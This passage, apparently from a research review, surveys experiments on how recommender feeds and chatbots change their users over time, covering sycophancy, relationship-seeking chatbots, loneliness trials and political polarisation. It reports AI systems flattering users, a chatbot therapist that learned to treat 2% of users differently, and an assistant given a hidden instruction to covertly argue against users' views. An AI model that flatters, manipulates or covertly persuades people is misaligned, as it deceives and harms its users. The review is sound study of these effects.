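Training on those ratings alone would therefore tend to encourage such conversations. But Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude drafted 3,600 conversations designed to invite problematic answers, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude then wrote 32 replies to each, and the reward model chose among them. Giving it more replies to choose from barely changed how often it chose a problematic one, which suggests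 that training on this broader reward would do little to encourage or discourage such answers.

### What RL adds

The name of the training method is a poor guide to what a system will exploit. Meta's "reinforcement learning" had the chatbot write four replies to a prompt and then trained it on the one with the highest score, which is close to supervised learning on selected examples. Population-based training did something similar with whole models. Both procedures keep whatever scored well, regardless of why it did.

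RL selects behavior in much finer detail than a product team can. Over thousands of updates, it can reward one kind of reply to one kind of person, which is how the chatbot therapist came to treat 2% of its users differently. A team running an A/B test among five versions would have been unlikely to find such a rule, though it might have picked a version that already contained it.

When a system is trained on longer-term rewards, it may gain more reward by changing people. The clearest evidence comes from simulations whose designers built in that incentive. The experiments with language models mostly show systems learning to please people as they already are. Meta's chatbot, the only one trained on real users' reactions in a published experiment, learned to say goodbye. It is too early to conclude that deployed chatbots or recommenders have learned to reshape their users for profit, or to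 rule it out as companies move from rewarding single replies to rewarding long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI proposed as a cure for sycophancy. Rewarding long-term satisfaction can correct for flattery that users later regret, but it also rewards any lasting change that makes users easier to satisfy.

Removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences would not ensure that those preferences stay the same. Krueger and colleagues point out that such a system also has no incentive to preserve them, and Carroll's one-step recommender changed its users' preferences substantially without gaining from it. A model can also keep influencing people without further training. OpenAI noted that ChatGPT's memory, which carries information from earlier conversations into later ones, sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general increase. With memory, a user's growing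 confidence in a bad idea can become part of the next input to a frozen model. If developers froze the chatbot therapist after its training, it would go on encouraging the same 2% of users, and each remembered conversation would make them easier to recognise.

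## Do feeds and recommendations change the people who use them?

In the simulations of recommenders, viewers' tastes changed because the designers assumed they would. Researchers test whether real people change by running field experiments that randomly give some of a platform's users a different feed. The largest recent experiments concern American politics, so they offer little evidence about other tastes and habits.

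Many of these studies measure *affective polarisation*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political party and towards the other. They usually use a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 to 100 degrees. Researchers also express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people ordinarily differ from one another. A shift of 0.12 SD would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile, and 0.03 SD to about the 51st.

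### What ranking by engagement selects

Large platforms mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning the chance that a user will click, reply, share or linger. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) examined which tweets this kind of ranking selected on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the ten tweets at the top of each user's ranked timeline and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all of these tweets in random order.

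The ranked tweets were more partisan than those in the chronological timeline (by 0.24 standard deviations, or SD) and more hostile to the other political side (0.24 SD), and they expressed more anger (0.47 SD). They also left readers feeling angrier (0.27 SD) and worse about the other side (0.17 SD). Users liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall, but they liked the political ones less than the political tweets in the chronological timeline.

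This is good evidence that ranking changes what people see and how they feel as they read it. However, users rated each tweet right after reading it, and the feeling may have passed by the next one. Milli and colleagues also tried a third timeline, made up of tweets each user had said they wanted. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan, mainly because fewer came from the other side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, so some of the slant in a feed would remain even if people chose every post deliberately.

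### Turning the algorithm off

During the 2020 US presidential election, academics worked with Meta researchers to run several experiments on Facebook and Instagram. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some users to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But over three months, their political knowledge and polarisation did not differ significantly from those of users who kept the algorithmic feed.

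*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes another of the experiments, in which the algorithm stayed on but demoted posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. Among 23,377 participants, the treated users got 36.2% of their content from like-minded sources, compared with 53.7% for the others. After up to three months, none of eight measures of political attitudes had changed detectably. The sample was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which makes this much more informative than a typical null result.

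*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed around the election, to limit false claims of voter fraud. In their data, untrustworthy news fell by about 24% as a share of all news views during a period that overlapped with the chronological experiment. Guess and colleagues were therefore comparing the chronological feed partly with an emergency version of the algorithm. That mostly undermines their finding that the algorithm showed people less untrustworthy content. The changes could also have hidden an effect on attitudes, though Bagchi and colleagues have no direct evidence that they did. The like-minded experiment is probably less affected, because both of its groups used the algorithmic feed.

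### Turning the algorithm on

Participants in the Meta experiments had used the platforms' algorithms beforehand, so if ranking has its main effect early on, removing it later might change little. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off on X, formerly Twitter. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the users had previously been on the chronological feed, and the experiment switched the algorithm on for half of them.

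Switching on the algorithmic feed moved people's views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. They became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to see President Zelensky of Ukraine positively. Their party loyalty and affective polarisation did not change. For users who had started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes, much like the result on Facebook.

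Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to whom people follow. X's algorithm showed users posts from accounts they did not follow. It favoured conservative posts, and it favoured political activists over news organisations. Users who had switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. Those new follows also changed their chronological feeds, in which conservative accounts wrote 60% more of the posts than in the feeds of users who had never switched. Turning off the algorithmic feed did not lead people who were already using it to unfollow such accounts.

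Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a complete loop. The algorithm's output led people to follow new accounts, those follows last until the user cancels them, and the accounts a user follows determine later feeds. The chronological feed only sorts posts by time and involves no learning, but it still shows posts from the accounts that the algorithm led people to follow.

The evidence that *opinions* last is less direct. Participants answered the final survey while still on their assigned feeds, so the study did not test whether people who had switched to the algorithm would keep their new views after leaving it. The evidence comes from other people, whose views did not change when they left the algorithm, but it may never have influenced them. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for such differences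 did not alter the result, but these users may also have differed in ways nobody measured, such as a stronger wish to control what they read. A cleaner test would switch the algorithm on for one group and later switch it off for half of them. The 60% figure is also uncertain, because only 599 participants recorded their feeds at the end. In percentage points, the estimate is 9.0, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 15.5.

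### Changing what the algorithm prefers

Turning a whole algorithm on or off changes many things at once. The experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) changed only participants' exposure to hostile political posts on X. A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed and used a language model to check political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. The extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others.

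The experiment had 1,256 participants and altered feeds for seven days during the 2024 election campaign. Seeing fewer hostile posts made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. Short surveys inside the feed also found changes in anger and sadness, but these were gone in a survey the day after the experiment. The change in warmth was still present then, but one day is too soon to call it lasting. Most participants noticed no difference in their feed, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

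A much longer experiment soon followed. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, altered the desktop feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, for up to six months around the same election. They tried five alternative algorithms:

- one promoted posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning;
- one did the same and also demoted insults and outrage;
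- one replaced political posts with others that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans;
- one replaced them with posts that both sides would probably find valuable;
- one added news from 95 outlets with varied political leanings.

Taken together, the five algorithms reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between the two parties on the thermometer shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own side. The two most effective algorithms, which demoted outrage and added news, each reduced polarisation by just over 0.04 SD. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, or support for partisan violence. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly, while time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day.

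Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 degrees to two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. This makes the effect sound larger than it is, because the rise has been slow, at about 0.6 degrees a year. However, the experiment may have underestimated the effect, because they could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. People took the last survey while the altered feeds were still running, so the experiment shows that an effect can be present after months of exposure, but not whether it would remain if the old ranking came back.

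### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change to the feed | People and duration | Effect on political attitudes | Links it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Ranked tweets compared with recent ones | 806, one sitting | 0.17 SD worse feelings about the other side, right after reading | Output changes feelings |
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off | Facebook and Instagram users, three months | None detected | Output changes what people see and how long they stay |
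| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer like-minded sources | 23,377, three months | None detected | Output changes what people see and click |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on or off | 4,965, seven weeks | 0.12 SD when switched on, none when switched off | All three for follows, only the first for opinions |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down or up | 1,256, seven days | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder | Output changes feelings |
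| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings | 9,386, up to six months | 0.027 SD less polarisation | Output changes feelings, for as long as it continues |

Part of the disagreement is about wording. The title of the like-minded experiment includes the words "not polarizing", and Stray and colleagues describe reducing polarisation, but seven of the eight estimates from Facebook were also within 0.03 SD of zero. Both experiments suggest that changing a feed for a few months has very little effect on the average person's political feelings.

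The experiments also differed in how much they changed what people read. Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, in feeds where about a tenth of posts had been hostile. In the like-minded experiment on Facebook, uncivil content fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw. If hostility makes people colder towards the other party, that experiment barely reduced the cause. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues also chose to reduce like-minded content rather than increase it, and they warn that an increase might have had a larger effect.

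A chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline for measuring an algorithm's influence. People tend to follow accounts that appear in their timelines, so years of ranking may have affected which accounts they follow. If so, studies that switch people to a chronological feed would underestimate the algorithm's influence.

Whether a study finds an effect also depends on which outcome it measures. Seven weeks on X changed people's opinions on the Trump investigations but not their party loyalty. This is unsurprising, since most people have had a party loyalty for years, whereas opinions on the investigations were fairly new in the summer of 2023. Affective polarisation is harder to explain this way, because a week of targeted reranking shifted it but seven weeks of X's ordinary algorithm did not.

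Studies can also find little effect because the exposure is very short. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Naijia Liu and colleagues had nearly 9,000 people use an imitation of YouTube that showed real videos. They made the recommendations balanced, slanted or increasingly slanted, and found only limited effects on people's policy views. Stray and colleagues place this work among studies of simulated platforms, whose results may not carry over to ordinary use. It is still evidence against the idea that a run of slanted recommendations quickly radicalises a typical viewer.

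According to Milli and colleagues, people often reach extreme YouTube channels by their own choice, through subscriptions and links from other sites, rather than by following a series of recommendations. On Facebook, users who saw fewer like-minded posts became more likely to react to, comment on or share the ones they did see. Their total engagement with such posts still fell, but less than it would have at their earlier rate.

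### Likes as rewards

Feeds also change people by rewarding what they post. The likes a post receives resemble the reward in RL, and the person who wrote it is the learner. The ranking algorithm influences how many people see the post, and therefore how many likes it can get.

Björn Lindström and colleagues tested this comparison in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (2021). They fitted models from RL theory to more than a million posts by over 4,000 people. The models predict that people will post at shorter intervals when likes arrive at a higher rate, much as an animal presses a lever faster when food comes more often. The data fitted this pattern, and in an experiment with 176 people, those who received more likes posted sooner.

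The rewards can also affect what people say. William Brady and colleagues (2021) studied expressions of moral outrage by 7,331 Twitter users. People whose outrage had earned more likes and shares than usual were more likely to express outrage later. Users also adapted to the norms of their networks, and those in more extreme networks, where outrage was common, responded less to likes. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) points out that this is evidence about what people express, not a direct measure of how angry they are. Someone may learn that outrage earns likes and express more of it without feeling any angrier.

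Researchers can't fully tell from real platform data whether users change their behavior because they learned from likes or because their circumstances changed. For example, a political scandal might bring a user more likes for outrage one day and more reasons to be outraged the next. Experiments that assign likes at random remove this problem, but they are small and brief.

Evidence is mixed for the related claim that moral and emotional language attracts more engagement. Milli and colleagues report that attempts to replicate it produced conflicting results, and that the original studies did not account for whom people had chosen to follow. Their own audit supports part of the claim, since Twitter's algorithm selected angrier tweets than the recent ones from the same accounts. Stray and colleagues cite a newer replication and meta-analysis, from 2025, in support of the claim.

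If the link holds, users learn which posts earn approval while the platform learns which posts hold attention. Neither has to plan far ahead. A user who repeats whatever did well yesterday can drift a long way over a year without intending to. But the studies of likes tracked people's posts, not their opinions, so they are evidence only of a lasting change in how people express themselves.

### Spirals that settle

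In the *reinforcing-spirals* account, which the communication researcher Michael Slater developed in the 2000s, people choose media that suit their existing interests and views. What they see may then strengthen those views, which affects what they choose next. A user's clicks are therefore poor evidence of a fixed preference, because earlier recommendations may have helped form the preference behind them.

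A spiral does not have to keep growing. Suppose v is how far a person leans to one side and e is how slanted their feed is. Each week the person keeps 80% of their leaning, takes on a little from the feed, and gets a constant push of 1 from the rest of life, such as family and television:

vₜ₊₁ = 0.8vₜ + 0.2eₜ + 1

With a balanced feed, eₜ is 0 and the leaning settles at 5. If the feed reflects the person's choices but is half as slanted as the person, then eₜ = 0.5vₜ. The equation becomes vₜ₊₁ = 0.9vₜ + 1, and the leaning settles at 10, twice its level with a balanced feed. The leaning would grow without limit only if the feed were always at least as slanted as the person, which is roughly what the rabbit-hole theory assumes.

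These numbers are invented, but they show why an experiment's length matters. A person who starts at 5 and gets the responsive feed will be at 5.5 after one week and about 7.6 after seven. An experiment would therefore detect a tenth of the eventual change if it ran for one week and about half if it ran for seven. An experiment on people who had already reached 10 would find no effect from more of the same feed, even though the feed accounted for half of their leaning.

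Li, Jiang and Liu stress that social conditions and other experiences can weaken a spiral as well as strengthen it. In real life, friends who disagree, a change of job or boredom could all weaken one. No experiment described here followed the same people through enough rounds of choice and influence to show whether their spiral was growing, levelling off or fading.

### How large could the effects be?

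The case for small effects is strong for the average adult and for politics. Political content and news each made up only about 7% of what the median American user saw on Facebook in 2020, probably with some overlap. People also get information from television, friends and work, and they are hard to persuade during a bitter campaign because most have already made up their minds. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that the information people see on social media may reflect their identity more than it creates their views.

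An average effect near zero could result from large effects in opposite directions that cancel out. Research on adolescents has found that social media use is associated with better moods for some and worse moods for others, though this does not establish what caused them. But in the like-minded experiment, Nyhan and colleagues tested 272 effects in subgroups divided by characteristics such as ideology and digital literacy, and found none that was significant after correcting for the number of tests. A vulnerable minority could still exist, but it would have to be small or unlike any of the groups they tested.

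Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that the effects are larger. She claims that recommenders learn from quick, emotional reactions because these are the easiest to predict, that feedback loops then amplify these reactions, and that the consequences appear in whole populations. Her paper is theoretical and contains no new measurements. But the field experiments don't test for population-wide effects, because they change the feeds of only a few thousand people.

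The MusicLab experiment, which Lerman cites, shows why this could matter, because a slight influence on each listener added up to large differences between groups. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts split visitors to a website into several groups and offered each group the same songs by unknown artists, ranked by that group's earlier downloads. Early downloads moved a song up the list, where more people tried it, and different groups ended up with different hits. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

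Something similar may happen with political content. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalised rankings that rewarded engagement increased the audience's polarisation and its consumption of ideologically extreme content. However, what people choose to consume under a particular ranking may be weak evidence of what they believe once they stop using it.

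Experiments that take people off a platform altogether give a rough idea of its overall effect on them. They can't isolate the effect of its ranking algorithm, because they also measure the effects of everything else the platform does, including contact with friends and time not spent elsewhere. According to Gauthier and colleagues, leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced users' political polarisation. A similar experiment in 2020 suggested that leaving reduced support for Trump, but the result missed the threshold that the researchers had set in advance.

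Experiments that take people off Facebook share another limit with those that change their feeds. Someone who leaves Facebook or gets a gentler feed still lives among people who use the ordinary one, and still hears from politicians and journalists who write with its ranking in mind. If ranking has made all of these people angrier, both groups in the experiment are exposed to that anger, so comparing the groups doesn't measure this shared effect.

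## Do chatbots change people over weeks of use?

Chatbots are easier to experiment on than feeds. Researchers can give one model several sets of instructions, randomly assign people to the resulting versions, and record every conversation without a platform's help. They can also leave the model unchanged for weeks, so any shift in people's reactions to it probably comes from a change in the people.

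Several such trials appeared in 2025 and 2026. Most report effects in standard deviations (SD), as the feed experiments did.

### Three weeks with a chatbot that agrees

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, ran five studies with 3,075 adults in the United States. They used different versions of one model, GPT-4o. The sycophantic version affirmed whatever the user thought. The neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides. Because GPT-4o tends to flatter by default, a second pass removed any validating language from the neutral version's drafts. A third version questioned the user's views.

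The longest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. One group had no chatbot and answered only the first and last surveys. The others each used one version of a chatbot for 12 conversations on personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which uncritical approval could do harm, so the results may overstate the effects of more ordinary conversations.

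Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to take a personal problem to their chatbot and to close friends and family. They still preferred friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale (0.19 SD) with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. Participants were also less satisfied with their social lives with the sycophantic version, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale (0.20 SD). The time they spent with other people did not differ between versions.

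Ibrahim and colleagues think that the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Users of the neutral version felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, compared with only 0.13 points for users of the sycophantic version. People with a smaller difference also tended to be less satisfied, but this correlation within the trial only makes the explanation plausible and doesn't establish it. A shorter study of 592 people is consistent with this explanation. After one conversation with the sycophantic version, participants expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (0.18 SD), and felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (0.26 SD).

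The shift towards asking the chatbot for advice appeared early and persisted for the three weeks, with little sign of growing. Nobody surveyed the participants after they stopped using the chatbot. These results compare two chatbots, so they measure the effect of flattery rather than the effect of using a chatbot.

In a separate study, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that its advice was the most useful. Training on preferences like these is part of what makes companies' models sycophantic.

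### Less appeal, more attachment

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how hard a chatbot tried to befriend its users. They worked inside the model, an open one called Llama-3.1-70B. As it processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h. The researchers trained a second list, v, that pushes the model towards relationship-seeking, and added it at one layer:

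h′ = h + λv

The multiplier λ controlled how warm and personal the model was. At 1 it was warm, disclosed things about itself and claimed feelings and experiences; at 0 it behaved as usual; at −1 it was cold and formal. Users could not easily override this setting by talking to the model, although they can override written instructions that way.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to a chatbot in one of five settings for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a survey a month later, bringing the total to 3,534.

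At the first session, people found the relationship-seeking settings 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings fell slightly for the relationship-seeking settings and rose slightly for the relationship-avoiding ones. Yet people with relationship-seeking settings were on average 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and this difference widened over the month. They also became about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no clear effect on this inclination a month later.

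The evidence that the chatbot's appeal faded is stronger than the evidence that attachment grew. Sadness rose in every group, by about 2 points a week, but most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot altogether. Another sign of attachment, the feeling that the chatbot understood them, declined over the month. That feeling increased in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, possibly because the models, topics or countries were different. The only measure of behaviour was whether participants chose to take extra time at the end to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were twice as high as in the trial with a single session, although Kirk and colleagues had not randomly divided people between the two trials.

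Judged by their individual trends, 23% of people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. If the two trends were unrelated and each was as likely to go up as down, a quarter of people would show this pattern by chance. The difference between groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern.

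Using a friendlier chatbot for four weeks had no measurable effect on well-being. The estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but a tiny average benefit or harm compared with the colder settings. People who discussed emotional matters ended up slightly worse off (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed politics.

Attachment and appeal both peaked at a moderate dose (λ = 0.5). When the researchers scored 100 models on the same scale, the median model released in 2025 scored about 0.28. Developers who make their models somewhat warmer would therefore move them towards the setting with the strongest effects, while a very effusive model might put people off.

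### Time with chatbots and time with people

The main results of both trials compare one kind of chatbot with another, so they provide little evidence on whether chatbots reduce the time people spend with each other. The same problem limits the best-known trial on loneliness, which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each person was randomly assigned to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average but socialised less. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so the season could explain either change.

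Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but they didn't assign the amount of use. A break-up in the second week, for example, might have made someone lonelier and also led them to talk to ChatGPT more.

The randomised part of the trial is also hard to interpret. Among people with the same amount of use, those with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those with text. But the voices also increased use, to about 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice compared with 4.4 with text. Adjusting for use can therefore distort the randomised comparison, because the treatment changed it.

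In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, using a browser extension that blocked 36 such services. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely (0.10 SD) and met people in person more often (0.18 SD). Their general well-being and the time they spent working did not change detectably.

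Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues when they would normally have asked the chatbot. If this explains the effect, a chatbot can reduce human contact even when people don't use it for companionship. The explanation also fits Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that social time was unchanged, because neutral and sycophantic chatbots both answer questions.

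Two weeks after the ban ended, the two-week group was still 0.16 SD less lonely. This is rare evidence for the second of the three links, that the change lasts, though the effect that lasted was that of *stopping* AI use. The evidence is weakened by the fact that everyone knew what they had given up, and those who managed two weeks earned $80. About 26% of the one-day group had dropped out by the end of the ban, compared with 14% of the two-week group, and only 442 people answered the later survey. The two-week group also reported still using AI less, so some of the difference may come from continued restraint.

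Loneliness fell by a similar amount in people who had been light or heavy daily users of AI, and fell more in those who had held an account for longer. This fits poorly with the correlation between daily use and loneliness in the OpenAI and MIT trial. Perhaps years of turning to a chatbot first matter more than minutes per day, but the researchers assigned neither, so the comparison is only suggestive.

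### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A chatbot can be flattering or warm in every reply, but it can argue for a policy only when the argument fits the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the effect of such occasional arguments. They built a general-purpose assistant that 3,160 American voters used for about four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some people's assistants had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The instruction limited these arguments to a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject was relevant.

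Attitudes moved by 0.034 SD, or about 1 percentage point in support for a payment of $1,500 a month (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7 points). Another group used an ordinary assistant for the eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view. That conversation moved their attitudes by 0.36 SD, or 21 percentage points.

Few people heard much of the covert argument. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never came across the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Rarity only partly explains the small effect, because the estimated effect on those who did receive the argument was only 0.068 SD. People whose usual conversations gave the assistant more openings received over twice as many arguments as those with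 few openings, but their views shifted no more. There was no sign of a gradual build-up across seven weekly surveys.

The contrast between 1 point and 21 points somewhat exaggerates the advantage of open persuasion, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect straight after the conversation. They measured the covert effect in a final survey, when a covert remark might have been weeks old. The covert effect was 0.10 SD among people whose conversations had offered an opening for such a remark in the 24 hours before that survey, and 0.06 SD among those who had an opening in the previous seven days. These were not random groups, but the pattern is consistent with the effect wearing off. The researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 21 points would have lasted.

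In a side experiment before the main trial, the researchers paid participants to discuss an assigned topic, social media, with the assistant, which either praised social media or gave a balanced account. The praise moved attitudes by 0.17 SD, and more than half of that effect (0.10 SD) remained three weeks later.

The hidden instruction made users slightly more inclined to think that the assistant was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD) and slightly less willing to keep using it (0.11 SD). This would somewhat limit a company that tried harder to persuade people. But the experiment covered one issue and used only an instruction, whereas a company could also train its model to be more persuasive.

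### Biased judgements

Chatbots and other AI systems can also pass on a bias that nobody intended. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2025) asked people whether sets of faces looked more happy or more sad on average. People called 53% of the sets sad, slightly too many. An algorithm trained on their answers exaggerated this tendency, calling 65% sad. When new participants saw the algorithm's answers alongside their own, they began to call more of the sets sad too. Exchanging answers with other people did not have the same effect.

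Here a human bias entered the training data, and the resulting system strengthened that bias in other people. None of the chatbot trials covers as much of this feedback loop. However, these were short laboratory tasks with an image classifier, and a quick judgement about faces is very different from an opinion that someone holds for months.

### Does the change return to the chatbot?

In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the chatbot kept no record of earlier conversations. Half of the participants in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues also had a chatbot without memory. Evidently, a fixed model that starts afresh in each conversation can have effects that differ between the first week and the last, because its users remember earlier conversations. As in the example of the viewer's attention span, the person can carry the effect from one session to the next.

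A changed user could still change what such a model outputs. Someone who has grown used to approval might describe a quarrel more one-sidedly and so receive more approval. Neither trial reports whether people's messages changed in this way, so the third link, in which the changed user affects the system, remains unconfirmed.

A chatbot with memory offers a more direct route. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) argues that people using such a chatbot are responding partly to something their own earlier conversations helped create. On this view, a person's 500th conversation is with a meaningfully different chatbot from their tenth. The paper is theoretical, and the trials that have compared chatbots with and without memory found smaller effects than it might suggest. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them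 and saw it as slightly more of a friend, but memory made no detectable difference to its appeal or to their well-being.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for five days. The chatbot had either no information about them, summaries of their earlier conversations, or a profile based on a survey. Repeated use mattered more than personalisation. People felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful each day, at much the same rate in all three groups.

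There was one hint of a feedback loop. The number of personal details people shared grew by about 0.25 per session when the chatbot had its summaries, and by 0.16 when it had no information. Each day's details went into the next day's summary, so people who shared more gave the chatbot more to use, which may have encouraged them to share even more. The effect is small, and the average difference between the two groups narrowly missed statistical significance. The chatbot with summaries also had extra instructions on personalising its replies, which affected how people took its advice on the first day, before there was anything to summarise.

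Changes in users can also affect the next model. If people who have spent a month with a friendly chatbot want more AI companionship, companies may supply it. None of these chatbot trials could detect this effect, because nobody retrained the models on the participants' conversations or choices.

### Effect sizes, self-report and drop-out

| Trial | People and duration | Main comparison | Effect | Drop-out | Measured after use ended or resumed? |
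|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364, three weeks | Sycophantic or neutral chatbot | 0.20 SD less satisfied with social life | 16% with a chatbot, 10% without | No |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028, four weeks | Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding | 6 points of 100 more sadness at parting; 0.00 SD on emotional health | 9% of those who began talking | Only after a single session |
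| Fang and colleagues | 981, four weeks | Voice or text | Less loneliness and dependence for equal use | 61% of recruits | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625, two weeks | Two weeks or one day without AI | 0.10 SD less lonely | 20%, unevenly | Yes, after two weeks: 0.16 SD |
| Velez and colleagues | 3,160, eight weeks | Covert persuasion or none | 0.034 SD | 19% | Only in the side experiment |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992, five days | Memory or no information | No difference in closeness | 10% | No |

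The effects on the average person are small, but flattery and giving up AI have effects several times larger than covert persuasion does. Their effects are also larger than that of alternative feeds, which reduced political hostility by 0.027 SD over six months. That comparison is rough, because satisfaction with one's social life last week is probably easier to shift than feelings about a political party. Some of the effects are barely distinguishable from chance.

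Nearly all of the results rely on self-reports, which did not always match behaviour when researchers also recorded it. After the two-week ban, participants reported using AI much less than the comparison group, but the ChatGPT records that some of them shared showed no clear difference. In the memory experiment, the rate at which people shared personal details grew faster, but they did not report disclosing more. Three weeks with a flattering chatbot may also change how a person uses a satisfaction scale without changing how their time with friends actually goes.

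Drop-out matters most in the OpenAI and MIT trial, which recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). People who disliked daily conversations with a chatbot, or noticed they were becoming too fond of them, may be missing from the results. The trials by Ibrahim, Kirk and Akbulut and their colleagues lost far fewer people, and at similar rates from each version of the chatbot.

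Another problem is that in most of these trials, researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot on a schedule, often about a topic from a list. Left to themselves, some would have stopped after two days and others would have talked for hours. The covert persuasion experiment came closest to ordinary use, and it mainly showed that the intended topic rarely came up.

### What several months might add

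Longer trials could show which of these trends continue. Sadness at parting must eventually level off or fall, because a rise of 2 points a week would cover the whole 100-point scale within a year. Relationship-seeking chatbots lost appeal so steadily that, at the same pace, their advantage over colder ones would have disappeared a little more than two weeks after the four-week trial ended. People might then abandon them or keep using them out of habit, but the trial was too short to show which.

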